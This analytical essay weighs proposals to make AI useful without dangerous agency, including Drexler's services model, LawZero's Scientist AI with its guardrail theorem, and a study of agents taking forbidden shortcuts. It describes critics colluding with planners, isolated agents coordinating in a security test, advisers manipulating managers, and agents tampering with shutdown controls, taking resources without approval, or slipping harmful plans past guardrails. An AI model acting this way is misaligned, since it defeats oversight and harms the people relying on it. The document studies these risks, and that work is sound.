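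Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has come to doubt that developers would welcome such limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that not all AI companies want to leave the race, because some do not believe in the risks and others are willing to take them. He therefore thinks little would change if the cautious ones withdrew. An agreement among companies works only if they would all rather slow down. Aguirre's limits would also bind companies that do not want to slow down, but governments would have to enforce them, and some governments want autonomous weapons for the same reason that trading firms want to remove the supervisor.

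## AI as a set of services

Aguirre would use the law to keep autonomy, generality and intelligence from coming together in one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought that developers would have good practical reasons to keep them apart anyway. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to do every task that people do, and do it better, without anyone building a single system that does them all. Many services would share the work, each with a job such as translating a document, designing a bridge or checking another service's design. He called the collection comprehensive AI services. Some could be agents, as long as their jobs had limits.

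### Jobs that end

Drexler often used translation as an example. An ideal translator would need to know a great deal about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, but its job would end once it had turned one text into another. Developers would train it for quality and efficiency. Any computing it used for something else, such as keeping itself running, would make it slower or more expensive, so training would tend to remove that activity. Drexler concluded that training a system harder on a bounded task narrows what it does.

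Bostrom held that an agent has a reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends into the future. An AI service whose task ends has no such reason beyond that point, but not every task has an end. Drexler also warned that broad knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. As developers automate each job, the results speed up the others. AI could therefore improve faster and faster without any one system improving itself or holding a long-term goal. One service would develop new services on request. This is Drexler's answer to Bostrom's worry that an economy contains too many tasks for people to write a program for each.

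### From services to agencies

Drexler updated the idea in *The Open Agency Model* in early 2023, after language models had become widely useful. "Agency" here means an organisation. People describe a goal to several AI models, which propose many different plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults, and most plans are discarded. People choose among the rest. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

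Drexler stressed that even when labour is divided into roles, large models of any ability could fill every one of them. In 2019 he had expected most services to be specialists, limited partly by what they had learned. By 2023 he thought the limits could come entirely from the role. His *Role Architectures*, also from 2023, proposes giving a language model a short task, particular inputs and a restricted set of actions. Drexler thought it much easier to make a model behave acceptably in a single role than to make one behave well in every possible situation, which seems very hard.

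He also wanted to change what developers reward planners for. If rejected advice is worth nothing, an adviser rewarded for results will try to maximise

chance that people accept the advice × value of the result if they do.

An AI adviser rewarded for actual results can raise its expected reward by making its advice harder to refuse. Drexler would reward it only for the results its plan would produce if accepted. Suppose that an honest plan would treat 900 million people, but the company's managers are only 50% likely to accept it. A worse plan with a more flattering summary would treat 700 million and has a 90% chance of being accepted. The expected number of people treated is 630 million for the worse plan and 450 million for the honest one, so an adviser rewarded for actual results would choose the worse plan. Drexler's adviser would choose the honest plan, because it would treat 900 million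 people if accepted, compared with 700 million for the other.

This removes a reason to manipulate the managers. Drexler said that avoiding harmful plans still depends on the quality of the plans and of the criticism. He also expected competition to work against his proposal, because developers paid according to demand for their systems' advice have a reason to make that advice appealing.

Drexler's model still includes planning, but no single planner pursues the whole aim from beginning to end. The model contradicts the training form of the inseparability claim, because no service needs to be rewarded for a result that is years away. It also contradicts the competition form, since Drexler argued that an agent with open-ended goals would offer customers no compelling advantage over a good set of services. Much of the same-cognition form is unaffected. A service that searches for ways to treat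 a billion people can come up with the shortened trial, and Drexler relies on other services and on people to reject it.

### Dividing up the treatment

Drexler discussed a similar case. He quoted Soares's warning about a machine told to cure cancer, and replied that it was hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for one system to learn. Laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee experiments and treatments, so he counted oversight as part of the job. Under his model, the company developing the treatment for a billion people might arrange the work like this:

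| Service | What it receives | What it produces | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | The shape of a viral protein and a million molecules | A ranked list of molecules | Which to test in the laboratory |
| Planning (several systems) | The target, the budget and the laboratory results | Competing plans for trials and delivery | Which plan to adopt, if any |
| Criticism (several systems) | The plans, without the planners' reasoning | Ways each plan could hurt patients, break the law or fail | Which objections the planners must answer |
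| Trial monitoring | Patients' records from one trial | Weekly reports to the company and the regulator | Whether to continue, change the dose or stop |
| Purchasing | One ingredient, a list of approved suppliers and a budget for three months | Orders | Whether to approve unusually large orders |
| Delivery | One country's stocks, roads and refrigerators | A monthly schedule | Which districts to supply first in a shortage |

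The plan to copy the AI to outside servers would probably fail in a system of separate services. A planning service might propose it, but a critic service would have a good chance of spotting it, and the purchasing service would have no permission to rent servers.

The shortened trial is harder to stop. The monitoring service correctly reports no liver injuries, because they appear only after its job is over, and the delivery service ships the drug on time. Every service has done its job. A critic could catch the problem if someone asked it to look for harms that appear late, but dividing the project has also created gaps between the jobs.

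The company also needs to react when things go wrong. Drexler expected AI to take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. He thought that strategic decisions could wait for people, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options. People can also approve a response in advance. US nuclear strategy takes years to plan but allows for an immediate counterstrike, and the company could likewise choose a backup supplier before any factory closes. Advance approval is a good reply to Gwern's argument about the disadvantage of waiting for people, at least for problems that somebody foresaw, but Soares's argument about long projects is mainly about problems that nobody foresaw.

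### Whether one agent would do better

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while less powerful ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

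His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He didn't object to AI made of parts, but he argued that developers who insist on parts people can understand will lose to developers who let training find the best structure. He added that if any useful component counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a brain can still be dangerous.

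Drexler's report gives reasons to prefer separate components. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component trained on playgrounds will have learned that children do this. The same component could be useful in many other products. Drexler also doubts that training one system on everything from driving to witty conversation would be efficient.

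The development of language models has since supported Ngo on this point. A single model can now write code, translate and discuss chemistry, which fits his prediction that it would be efficient to unify services that need similar abilities. Drexler's later proposal allows for this by letting one model fill many roles. But dividing the work into roles may still make a system more expensive to run. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* guessed that the extra checking would multiply the computing needed by 10 to 20, and expected companies to pay for it when they would be liable for damage the AI caused. The competition form of the argument depends on how large this overhead is.

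Ngo also worried about whatever combines the services. In the treatment project, this would be the system that detects a delay in the trial and instructs the purchasing service to order less. A system trained to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world, and its training might have to cover very long projects so that it could learn to monitor complicated plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide up this system too, in which case they would again disagree about how well the divided version could compete.

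Ngo expected companies to remove people as well. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, there's no reason to keep her, and the company might tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler nevertheless predicts that senior people will keep their authority, because giving it up would bring increasing risks and shrinking benefits. That is plausible for them, since they don't want to lose their own jobs, but less plausible for a manager who has to approve 200 orders a day.

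### Danger inside a service

In 2022 Soares argued that dividing AI into services would fail. Either the services would lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid the hard part by having people and narrow services carry out a pivotal act.

The open agency model does not depend on its services being weak, so Soares's first possibility does not apply to it. It also does not require one dominant AI to protect the world. Drexler wanted many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, though he conceded that this might take more human coordination than people can manage.

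Soares's other possibility is more serious. If training has given a planner a long-term goal of its own, a prompt that describes a short task does not remove that goal. The planner could write plans that serve it, and the company would depend on the critics to notice. This safeguard could fail if the critics cooperated with the planner.

Drexler argued that designers could easily prevent such collusion. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and know that they are in this position. It is also easier if the deception can succeed even when some of them refuse to join. Designers can change each of these conditions by using many critics with different training and opposing tasks, giving each one only the information it needs, and keeping it from remembering earlier cases. A single critic that reports the problem can then make the deception fail,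 so adding critics can make the arrangement safer even if the company does not fully trust any of them.

The argument is weaker if copies of one model fill all the roles. Suppose each critic misses a tenth of the harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful plan in a thousand will get past three critics. But if half of each critic's misses come from a weakness that all the copies share, at least one harmful plan in 20 will get past them, however many critics there are. Using models from different developers would help, unless those models had learned the same weakness from similar data.

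Keeping systems apart can also fail in practice. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated during a security test that July.

Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. As an example, one reader suggested that if services with larger budgets do better work, a company that keeps the best performers may end up with an organisation that constantly pushes for more resources, even though nobody gave any part of it that goal.

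### Porting Bun

A large software project in May 2026 used an arrangement much like the one Drexler described. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a year, but copies of Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days.

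Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set it to work on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows over the whole project. Each workflow repeatedly took a task from a list, had Claude do it and had other copies review the result. At one stage 64 copies were working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong and did not see the writer's reasoning. They caught one piece of code that compiled but would have released the same block of memory twice.

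The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the copies wrote the code in about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours. Sumner says Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June. He works for Anthropic and so has an interest in making its model look good, but Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

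The port supports Drexler's account of how to organise a large project. Each copy of Claude had a bounded task, and the copies that wrote the code were separate from those that criticised it. The overall aim was in Sumner's head, the guide and the workflows, so no copy had to pursue it for the full 11 days. The copies saved 6,502 sets of changes, about 25 an hour day and night, so Sumner could not have approved every step. Instead he monitored the workflows and had Claude edit them when something went wrong.

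The port was also plainly the work of agents, since each copy of Claude chose and took actions over many steps. Drexler's model allows for this, but the port looks more like his 2023 version than his 2019 one, because a general model filled every role. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code wants it accepted, while the Claude that reviews it wants to find problems. If so, the same model had opposite aims depending on its instructions, as Christiano's account of wanting would predict.

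The port is mixed evidence on the training form of the claim. By dividing up the work, Sumner showed that AI can finish a long project without any one system pursuing the result throughout. But he started with a model that Anthropic had already trained, so the port does not show that a model could become this good at programming without outcome-based training on long tasks.

The copies also got in each other's way. About two minutes into the full run, one set aside unfinished changes in files they were all using, another brought changes back, and then a command discarded unsaved work. Nothing suggests they were colluding. Each command is routine for a programmer working alone. Sumner dealt with the problem by having Claude add a rule against these commands to the workflow.

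The Bun port was unusually easy to divide because the old code specified what each new file should do, and an existing test suite with a million checks could show whether the result worked. The treatment project has no such specification or tests. Nobody gave the same job to a single long-running agent, so the port does not show whether dividing the work made it slower or better. A task like writing Ngo's essay would be a harder test of Drexler's model, because much of the work lies in deciding what the parts should be.

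## Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Drexler divided the planning among many systems. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, instead wants the most intelligent part of an AI to have no goals to plan for. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It is the most developed attempt to refute the inseparability claim.

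*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks the actions an untrusted agent proposes and blocks those likely to cause harm. Developers could use it to help build more advanced AI, a job that Bengio considers too dangerous to give to agents.

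### Three parts of agency

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. The researchers expect that removing any one pillar would greatly reduce the danger, so they plan to limit affordances and goal-directedness and make the system as intelligent as they can.

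Proponents of Scientist AI compare it to the laws of physics, which give the same prediction for a falling apple whether or not someone is under the tree. A chess engine, by contrast, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained with a double penalty for mistakes about one class does. By this definition, even a fire alarm tuned to avoid missing fires has a slight preference, so the definition covers much more than the stubborn pursuit of goals that worries supporters of the inseparability claim.

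The same-cognition form of the claim requires only intelligence, because a system without goals could still search for plans if someone asked it to. Whether limiting the other two pillars is enough depends on what people do with the predictor's answers.

### Recording who said what

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, sell or entertain, so they pick up ways of pursuing goals along with facts about the world. LawZero's first step, called contextualization, is to rewrite each text as a record that somebody said it. "The drug causes no liver injuries" becomes "The manufacturer's trial report said that the drug causes no liver injuries", which is true even if the drug does cause liver injuries. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would go into the training data as plain facts.

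The predictor then has to explain the records. Whenever it explains why someone said X, the training procedure makes it consider "X is true" as a possible cause, alongside others such as "the company stopped the trial too early". Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug like this one is harmless 80% of the time. Suppose also that a manufacturer reports no injuries 95% of the time when the drug is harmless and 60% of the time when it isn't. After reading the report, the predictor should put the chance that the drug is harmless at

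(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

If a thousand websites then copied the report, this figure should hardly change, because the copies come from the report and add little new evidence. An ordinary language model trained on the copies would become more likely to repeat the sentence. Users would phrase their questions to Scientist AI in the form it learned for facts, so that it answers with its estimate of the truth rather than what a person would probably say.

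This depends on the factual form keeping its ordinary meaning in subjects where the data contain almost no confirmed facts, such as politics and psychology. When asked at a conference which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the meaning of these inferred statements might drift. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out instead of what a person would say.) "The drug is safe" might come to mean something closer to "experts would call the drug safe". The two differ in the cases where a guardrail matters most, such as when a trial that ended a month too soon has convinced the experts.

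### Training without a stake in the result

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on all the data. If *P*₀ is the starting probability, *D* the data, *x* the context and *y* the statement in question, the target is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Training reduces a loss *J* that equals zero only when the predictor *Q* gives this probability for every question. LawZero calls such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and the starting assumptions but never on their own effects, though they can still be wrong.

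The central rule is consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on what the model's predictions cause in the world. This excludes outcome-based training and even rewarding the predictor when its published forecasts prove accurate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a system rewarded for future accuracy could gain by obtaining more computing power or by making the world simpler to predict, for example by killing everyone. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but developers could not favour one version over another for having consequences they liked.

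*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* expresses the rule as a symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. The loss has to satisfy

*J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*).

Suppose two towns are equally likely to get a new factory, and a predictor's forecasts tip the decision towards the first. If training gives the predictor a better score for tipping the decision that way, swapping the towns would give it a worse score, so the training breaks the rule.

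The paper uses a counter that moves one step left or right along a line to show what the symmetry can and can't prevent. The higher the predicted chance of a step to the right, the more likely that step becomes. To hold the counter at position 5, a predictor would have to forecast "right" whenever the counter was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any push it gives at position 3 must be matched by an opposite push at position −3. It could still hold the counter at 0, because pushing towards 0 from both sides is symmetrical. The protection the rule gives in a realistic setting depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which the paper does not analyse.

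Commercial developers would also have to change how they choose between finished models. In ordinary product testing, a company might release two versions and keep the one with more subscription renewals. That would be selecting a predictor for its effects on people, much as YouTube did with recommendations, which consequence-invariant training by definition excludes.

### Where the agency goes

A system that only assigns probabilities can't suggest a hypothesis or write an argument. Scientist AI therefore has a second component, a generator, which proposes possible causes and lines of reasoning. The predictor then neutrally estimates how likely each step is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to mathematical systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks proofs from a powerful prover that nobody has to trust. The generator may produce a misleading argument for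 a drug's safety, as long as the predictor gives the false steps low probabilities.

Ordinary code, the scaffold, passes questions to these components and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. People choose both the harm and the threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so the scaffold would withhold the answer if α were 0.5 but release it if α were 1.

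Critics can object that an agent can still be built around a predictor that has no goals. For example, a classifier could estimate the chance of winning after each legal chess move and have no preference about the result. Combined with one line of code that plays the move with the highest estimate, it would form a program that plays chess to win, or to lose if the line picked the lowest estimate instead.

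LawZero's researchers accept this, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that the whole system may be an agent even when the predictor is not. They reply that the goal would be in code that people can read and change, as in Christiano's example of a model that finds the best action for any goal. This is a good answer to the training form of the inseparability claim, according to which goals will become embedded in the model itself. But the one-line change would also make the predictor easy to misuse.

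Preventing misuse may make Scientist AI less useful. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave. For example, they would block a question about what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Taken literally, the restriction would also prevent the company that is developing the treatment for a billion people from asking how a health ministry would react to a delay. A company with special access might avoid the restriction, but its version would then lack what could make the public version safe.

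### Forecasts that change the future

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose pharmacists order a new drug normally if the published chance of a shortage is below 50% and hoard it if the chance is higher. Suppose also that the real chance of a shortage is 10% if they order normally and 90% if they hoard. Both 10% and 90% would then be accurate forecasts, so training a model for accuracy can't determine which one it gives, even though the choice affects whether patients get the drug.

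A forecast *q* is consistent with its own effects if

*q* = *Q*(shortage | the system publishes *q*).

LawZero's approach is to ask the predictor what would happen if the system published a forecast of 10%, 90%, and so on. Each of these questions has one correct answer. A forecast is consistent if it would still be accurate once published. If several are consistent, the scaffold uses a written rule to choose among them, such as preferring the one that leads to the least harm. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. For example, if the government sent emergency supplies whenever the forecast exceeded 50%, a high forecast would prevent the shortage and a low one would let it happen. The scaffold would then publish the number closest to being right.

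Bengio and colleagues had earlier suggested having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events through its predictions. But the predicted chance of a shortage, for example, would assume that no forecast had been published, and may be wrong once one is.

Asking the predictor what each forecast would cause is the better solution if it can answer accurately, but Fornasiere and colleagues call getting accurate answers an open problem. The existing data contain few examples of a trusted AI publishing different forecasts in the same situation. LawZero suggests adding results from small artificial cases to the data, but a game with a few forecasts may be a poor guide to how a national drug market reacts. The scaffold would also still choose which future to bring about. People can inspect the rule it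 follows, but they will not inspect each choice if it publishes millions of forecasts a day.

### The safety theorem

A perfectly trained predictor would match its target exactly. Real training is imperfect, and might produce a nearly accurate predictor whose remaining errors all help bring about some harmful result. The 2026 theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

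Designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same loss *J*. It uses two quantities:

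- *R*_shell is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof is short. Training can raise the dangerous share of a band to *C*_bad × *R*_shell at most. Since this is true of every band, it is true of all of them together, however training spreads the predictors among the bands. Everything therefore depends on the size of the two numbers. These values are invented:

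| *R*_shell | *C*_bad | Bound on the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1, which rules nothing out |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10, which rules nothing out |

Bengio argues that *R*_shell is tiny by comparing a dangerous predictor to a winning strategy in Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Go programs find winning strategies anyway because their developers reward them for winning, so *C*_bad matters as much as *R*_shell. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to keep *C*_bad small by never rewarding progress towards a harmful event.

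The paper applies similar arithmetic to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. The paper calls the figures illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence.

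However, that number is so small because the errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose instead that one predictor in 100 has a general blind spot for harms that build up slowly. That single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and *R*_shell would be about 1 in 100 however many messages were involved, as in the last row of the table. The paper concedes that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that make them dangerous barely affect the training loss. This could well be true of errors about slow harms that have few records in the data.

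Nobody can currently calculate either number. Researchers could show that *R*_shell is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not show that it is small. The theorem states precisely which conditions must hold for the training to be safe, but so far only informal arguments support the claim that they do.

Another result in the paper uses neither number. As training approaches perfection, the predictor becomes as safe as the Bayesian posterior, provided the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This supports the 2025 claim by Bengio and colleagues that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, in contrast to current models. But even an ideal reasoner may approve a harmful action if the data do not reveal the hazard. If nobody has recorded the drug's late liver injuries, a perfectly trained predictor could underestimate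 them, and it would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger using the same posterior.

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover chance errors that cause harm, people who misuse accurate answers, agents built on the predictor, or several predictors working together. The paper lists the requirements for contextualization but gives no working algorithm for it, so nobody can yet run the whole training process it describes.

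*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true, but the inseparability claim is about usefulness, and the treatment project needs more than accurate probabilities. The system is also less useful if the guardrail rejects a good plan or the scaffold acts less skilfully than a trained agent would.

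### Science without a wish to experiment

Gwern's argument that a system learns faster by choosing its own data also applies to Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that Scientist AI would have no drive to settle an open question. If two theories explained the data equally well, it would average their predictions.

Bengio's answer is that a good predictor can work out which experiment would be most informative without wanting to run it. Suppose the company has two explanations for the liver injuries, each with a probability of 50%. The dose may be too high, or the drug may react with another medicine. Let halving the dose reduce injuries with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. The expected information gain is

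uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it,

which comes to about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A different test, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, would yield only about 0.007 bits. The predictor can therefore show that the first experiment is about 70 times as informative, and people or a scaffold can decide whether to run it. The guardrail can estimate the risk to patients beforehand.

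Appendix C.1 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies the same division to tools. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations to make the current answer more accurate, and any new document has to go through contextualization first. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its developers must reward it for improving the predictions, not for effects in the world. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions would depart from the design and bring back the pressure towards hidden goals.

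This reply, like the similar one for tool AI, is less convincing for skills that agents learn through huge numbers of attempts, such as navigating unfamiliar websites. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn these from recordings of what any agent did and what happened next. That might work, but if the best recordings come from agents with outcome-based training, developers would have to keep building those riskier agents to train the safe system.

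### From predictor to agent

Early descriptions of Scientist AI stressed that it was not an agent. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said that he could have explained this better and that LawZero intended to turn the predictor into a capable agent. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would use those estimates to choose its actions. He thinks such an agent might be more capable than current ones, because the training would force its reasoning to be coherent step by step.

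If he is right, the strongest form of the inseparability claim is false, because customers would get an effective planner without the danger. He said that the same kind of mathematics would guarantee the agent's safety. The theorem published that July does not provide that guarantee, and LawZero says agents are a subject of current research.

The agent would also have to search for plans, and some of those it found would be harmful. Suppose the scaffold collects a million candidate plans for the treatment project, of which 10,000 are harmful. The predictor checks every plan and wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, which would be an excellent record for any human reviewer. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If the error rate stays the same, a larger search lets through more:

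| Candidate plans | Harmful plans | Harmful plans expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

The risk depends on how the agent chooses among the plans that pass. If it picks one at random from the million-plan search, the chance that the plan is harmful is about one in a million. If it picks the plan most likely to succeed, and hiding liver injuries makes success more likely, the one harmful plan that passed may rank first. The chance of adopting a harmful plan could then be as high as 63%, even though the predictor has no goals and no intent to deceive.

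The theorem does not rule out this failure, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and this failure may need only one accidental error about one plan. The paper also proves that, if training converges as assumed, confident errors become rare among the questions people ask the predictor. But a search that examines a million plans and keeps the best of those that pass is likely to find these rare errors.

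The problem is worse if the search learns from the guardrail's decisions, because it can then concentrate on the kinds of plan that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio agrees that no imperfect guardrail can withstand such an intelligent opponent. He would use one network for both planning and estimating harm, and train it so that the planning part does not seek out plans for which the harm estimates are unreliable. The predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the scaffold would reject plans whose risk it could not judge.

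That second safeguard would help a great deal if the predictor could identify where it was likely to be wrong. If it flagged as uncertain 99% of the harmful plans it would otherwise have passed, the expected number getting through the million-plan search would fall from 1 to 0.01. The safeguard would also reject any good plans flagged as uncertain, and original plans are more likely to be flagged than familiar ones. It would not catch confident mistakes, such as those caused by an undetected blind spot.

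Checking each plan step by step could further reduce the number of harmful plans that pass. If every harmful plan contained three harmful steps, and the predictor missed each with an independent probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harmful plans that pass would be 10,000 × 0.0001³, or 0.00000001. But the same network would make all three checks, so a weakness that made it miss the first step could make it miss the others. The shortened trial would be even harder to catch because each step looks acceptable by itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result, and leaves it to the designers of a particular system to rule this out.

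The company could also search less or, like a quantilizer, choose less aggressively among the plans that pass, though either would make the system somewhat less useful. Otherwise the predictor has to improve as the search grows. To keep the expected number of harmful plans that pass at 0.01 in a search of 100 million candidates, the predictor could miss only one in every 100 million harmful plans, an error rate 10,000 times lower than the one assumed above.

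A planner built from an honest predictor could be both useful and reasonably safe under any of these assumptions, but none of them follows from the predictor's lack of goals. Scientist AI offers a serious alternative to outcome-based training, but whether the same-cognition form of the claim holds remains a question about error rates.

### Whether it can arrive in time

Leading companies already sell agents and spend far more than LawZero can. Bengio said in the interview that it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected government support to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He thinks that would pay for a proof of concept. A full agent would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, so a company or government would have to build it or pay for it.

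He expects Scientist AI to cost little more to train than a current model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of network and the same raw data. But the theorem's guarantee holds only for a model trained from scratch. Developers could instead continue training an existing model with the new loss and the rewritten data, which would be much cheaper. That model would inherit whatever goals the original had acquired, and developers could find out only by testing how many remained.

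Because time is short, LawZero plans to begin with the guardrail, which needs no agent and could be useful before the mathematics applies to it. Adding an equally large predictor to an existing agent would roughly double the computing needed to train the system, though Bengio thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. Companies already pay for systems that monitor their agents, so they might be more willing to pay for a guardrail than for replacing the agents. However, a guardrail would make agents with outcome-based training safer to sell, which could give companies less reason to replace them.

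Neither of LawZero's 2026 papers reports experiments. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to retrain larger existing ones, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. Success would support the case for the predictor and the guardrail. To test his claim about agents, researchers would need to give a Scientist AI agent and an ordinary agent of the same size the same long projects and let both search equally hard for plans. They would then compare how much each agent achieved and how many harmful plans got through.

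## Controlled experiments

No one has yet run the experiments that would test Scientist AI. Researchers have tested how often ordinary AI agents take forbidden steps that would help them finish a job, and whether stronger agents do so more often. Others have changed how agents learn, to see whether the unwanted behaviour stops and how much ability the agents lose.

### Taking the shortcut

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources and avoid being turned off when this helps with their task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often ten language models did things like this in routine computing jobs. Each of the seven jobs had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of credit for its cloud servers. The agent can scale back the team's services and request more credit, or take credit from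 another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the agent can run a program under someone else's account or interfere with the controls that are about to shut down its machine.

The instructions did not mention the shortcut, so agents had to discover it among their files and tools. Every model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. A program inspected the files and services afterwards, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account of what it had done. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including two that the researchers reclassified by hand. The researchers report most of their results as differences between conditions, and the counts below follow from those differences and the total:

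| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the agent is monitored | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the framing is existential | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
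| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. In a quarter of the runs, the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate to nearly 18%. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

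When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. They seem to have chosen it because it worked, as the same-cognition form of the claim would predict. A human employee with permission would presumably do the same, so this pattern is not alarming by itself.

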